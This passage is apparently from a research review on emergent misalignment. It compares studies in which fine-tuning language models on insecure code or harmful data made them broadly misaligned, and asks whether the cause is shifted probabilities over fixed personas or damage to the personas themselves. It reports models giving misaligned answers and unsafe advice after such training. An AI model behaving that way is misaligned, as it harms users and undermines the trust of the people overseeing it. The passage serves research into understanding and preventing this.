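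The evidence that spreading bad data over several domains increases misalignment is also weaker than it first appeared. The study measured misalignment by how much training raised the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers. Training on four domains together raised it by 12.6 nats more than adding up the weight changes from four separate runs, a difference of about a tenth of the total increase. If the measure also counts prewritten harmless answers, which became more likely too, the difference becomes −9.2 nats. In free replies, the four-domain model was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-domain models, but this difference was not statistically significant. One mixture of only two domains reached 41.0%.

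A single independent researcher carried out the study on one model. The directions come from an instruction-tuned model, so they may have formed during post-training rather than pretraining. Extracting them from the base model would settle this. The answer matters for the persona selection model, which assumes that the characters come from pretraining.

### Do the characters stay the same?

These tests all concern the Assistant, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tested the other characters that a model can play. Models from four families answered a 30-item moral questionnaire in the role of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered each item ten times. Each family had an original version, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code.

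The models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Across the four model families, insecure code increased the differences between characters' average answers by 70% on average. The study's measure of stability across a character's repeated answers fell by 75% after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, so the harmful training had not simply made the models less capable.

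A pure reweighting of fixed characters makes a prediction about the differences between characters. Suppose character $i$ gives an average rating of $m_i$, and fine-tuning makes the model slip into one dark character with average rating $m_D$ on a fraction $\lambda$ of occasions. The new average is

$$(1-\lambda)\,m_i+\lambda\,m_D,$$

so the spread between characters shrinks by the factor $1-\lambda$. The measured spread grew in all four families. This counts against reweighting, but less strongly than it seems to. The study sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that raises the ratio between the probabilities of two answers to the tenth power. A modest shift towards the dark character could then leave some characters' answers unchanged and reverse others completely, which would increase the spread.

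The content of the answers is more informative. When the original models played toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. When the models trained on insecure code answered without a role, both ratings stayed high, and most of these models rated all the moral categories highly. None of the toxic characters in the test would answer that way, although a dark character outside the test might. The study interprets the pattern as a loss of distinctions between concepts such as "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful".

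It also recorded the activations of one model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many independent directions they varied along. This number would not change if every character moved the same distance towards a dark type, or if all the differences between characters shrank by the same factor. In the last layer, it fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged across all layers, the gap between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point, and there was one training run per condition. This is some evidence that the characters had become less distinct, but only close to the output.

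*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cited in *Persona-Model Collapse*, found that harmful answers after fine-tuning depend on how close a question is to the average of the training data. When a model was instead prompted to act as an evil character, harmful answers had a different relationship with this distance. The two relationships should be similar if fine-tuning worked like a general switch to such a character.

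The findings can be sorted by how much the simplest account, fixed characters with new probabilities, has to change to fit them.

| Finding | What fits it |
|---|---|
| Rates in two domains stay on one line across models and most training settings | Fixed characters, if the ordinary Assistant's baseline differs between domains |
| Training late layers spreads unsafe advice less at the same rate in the training domain | Probabilities that depend on the prompt, or a change in how a character behaves in one domain |
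| A behaviour stays tied to one system prompt | Probabilities that depend on the prompt, or a new local habit |
| Adding existing persona directions to an untouched model makes it misaligned | Fixed characters |
| Human-written texts about villains do not cause misalignment, but assistant-style replies do | Fixed characters, since a text about a villain is weak evidence about its author |
| Role-played characters become more extreme and less distinct | Probably a change in the characters themselves |

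If the probabilities can depend on the prompt, the account can fit almost any pattern of spread. A theory would have to predict those probabilities from something measured beforehand. Of the candidates here, researchers have tested only the distance from the default persona for this purpose.

*Persona-Model Collapse* proposes an experiment that would distinguish the last row from the others. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while penalising changes in the questionnaire answers it gives when playing other characters, then check the result on characters and questions that the penalty did not cover. If the Assistant still becomes broadly misaligned while the other characters stay intact, a shift in probabilities is enough to cause emergent misalignment. If the misalignment disappears along with the damage to the characters, that damage may be part of its cause.
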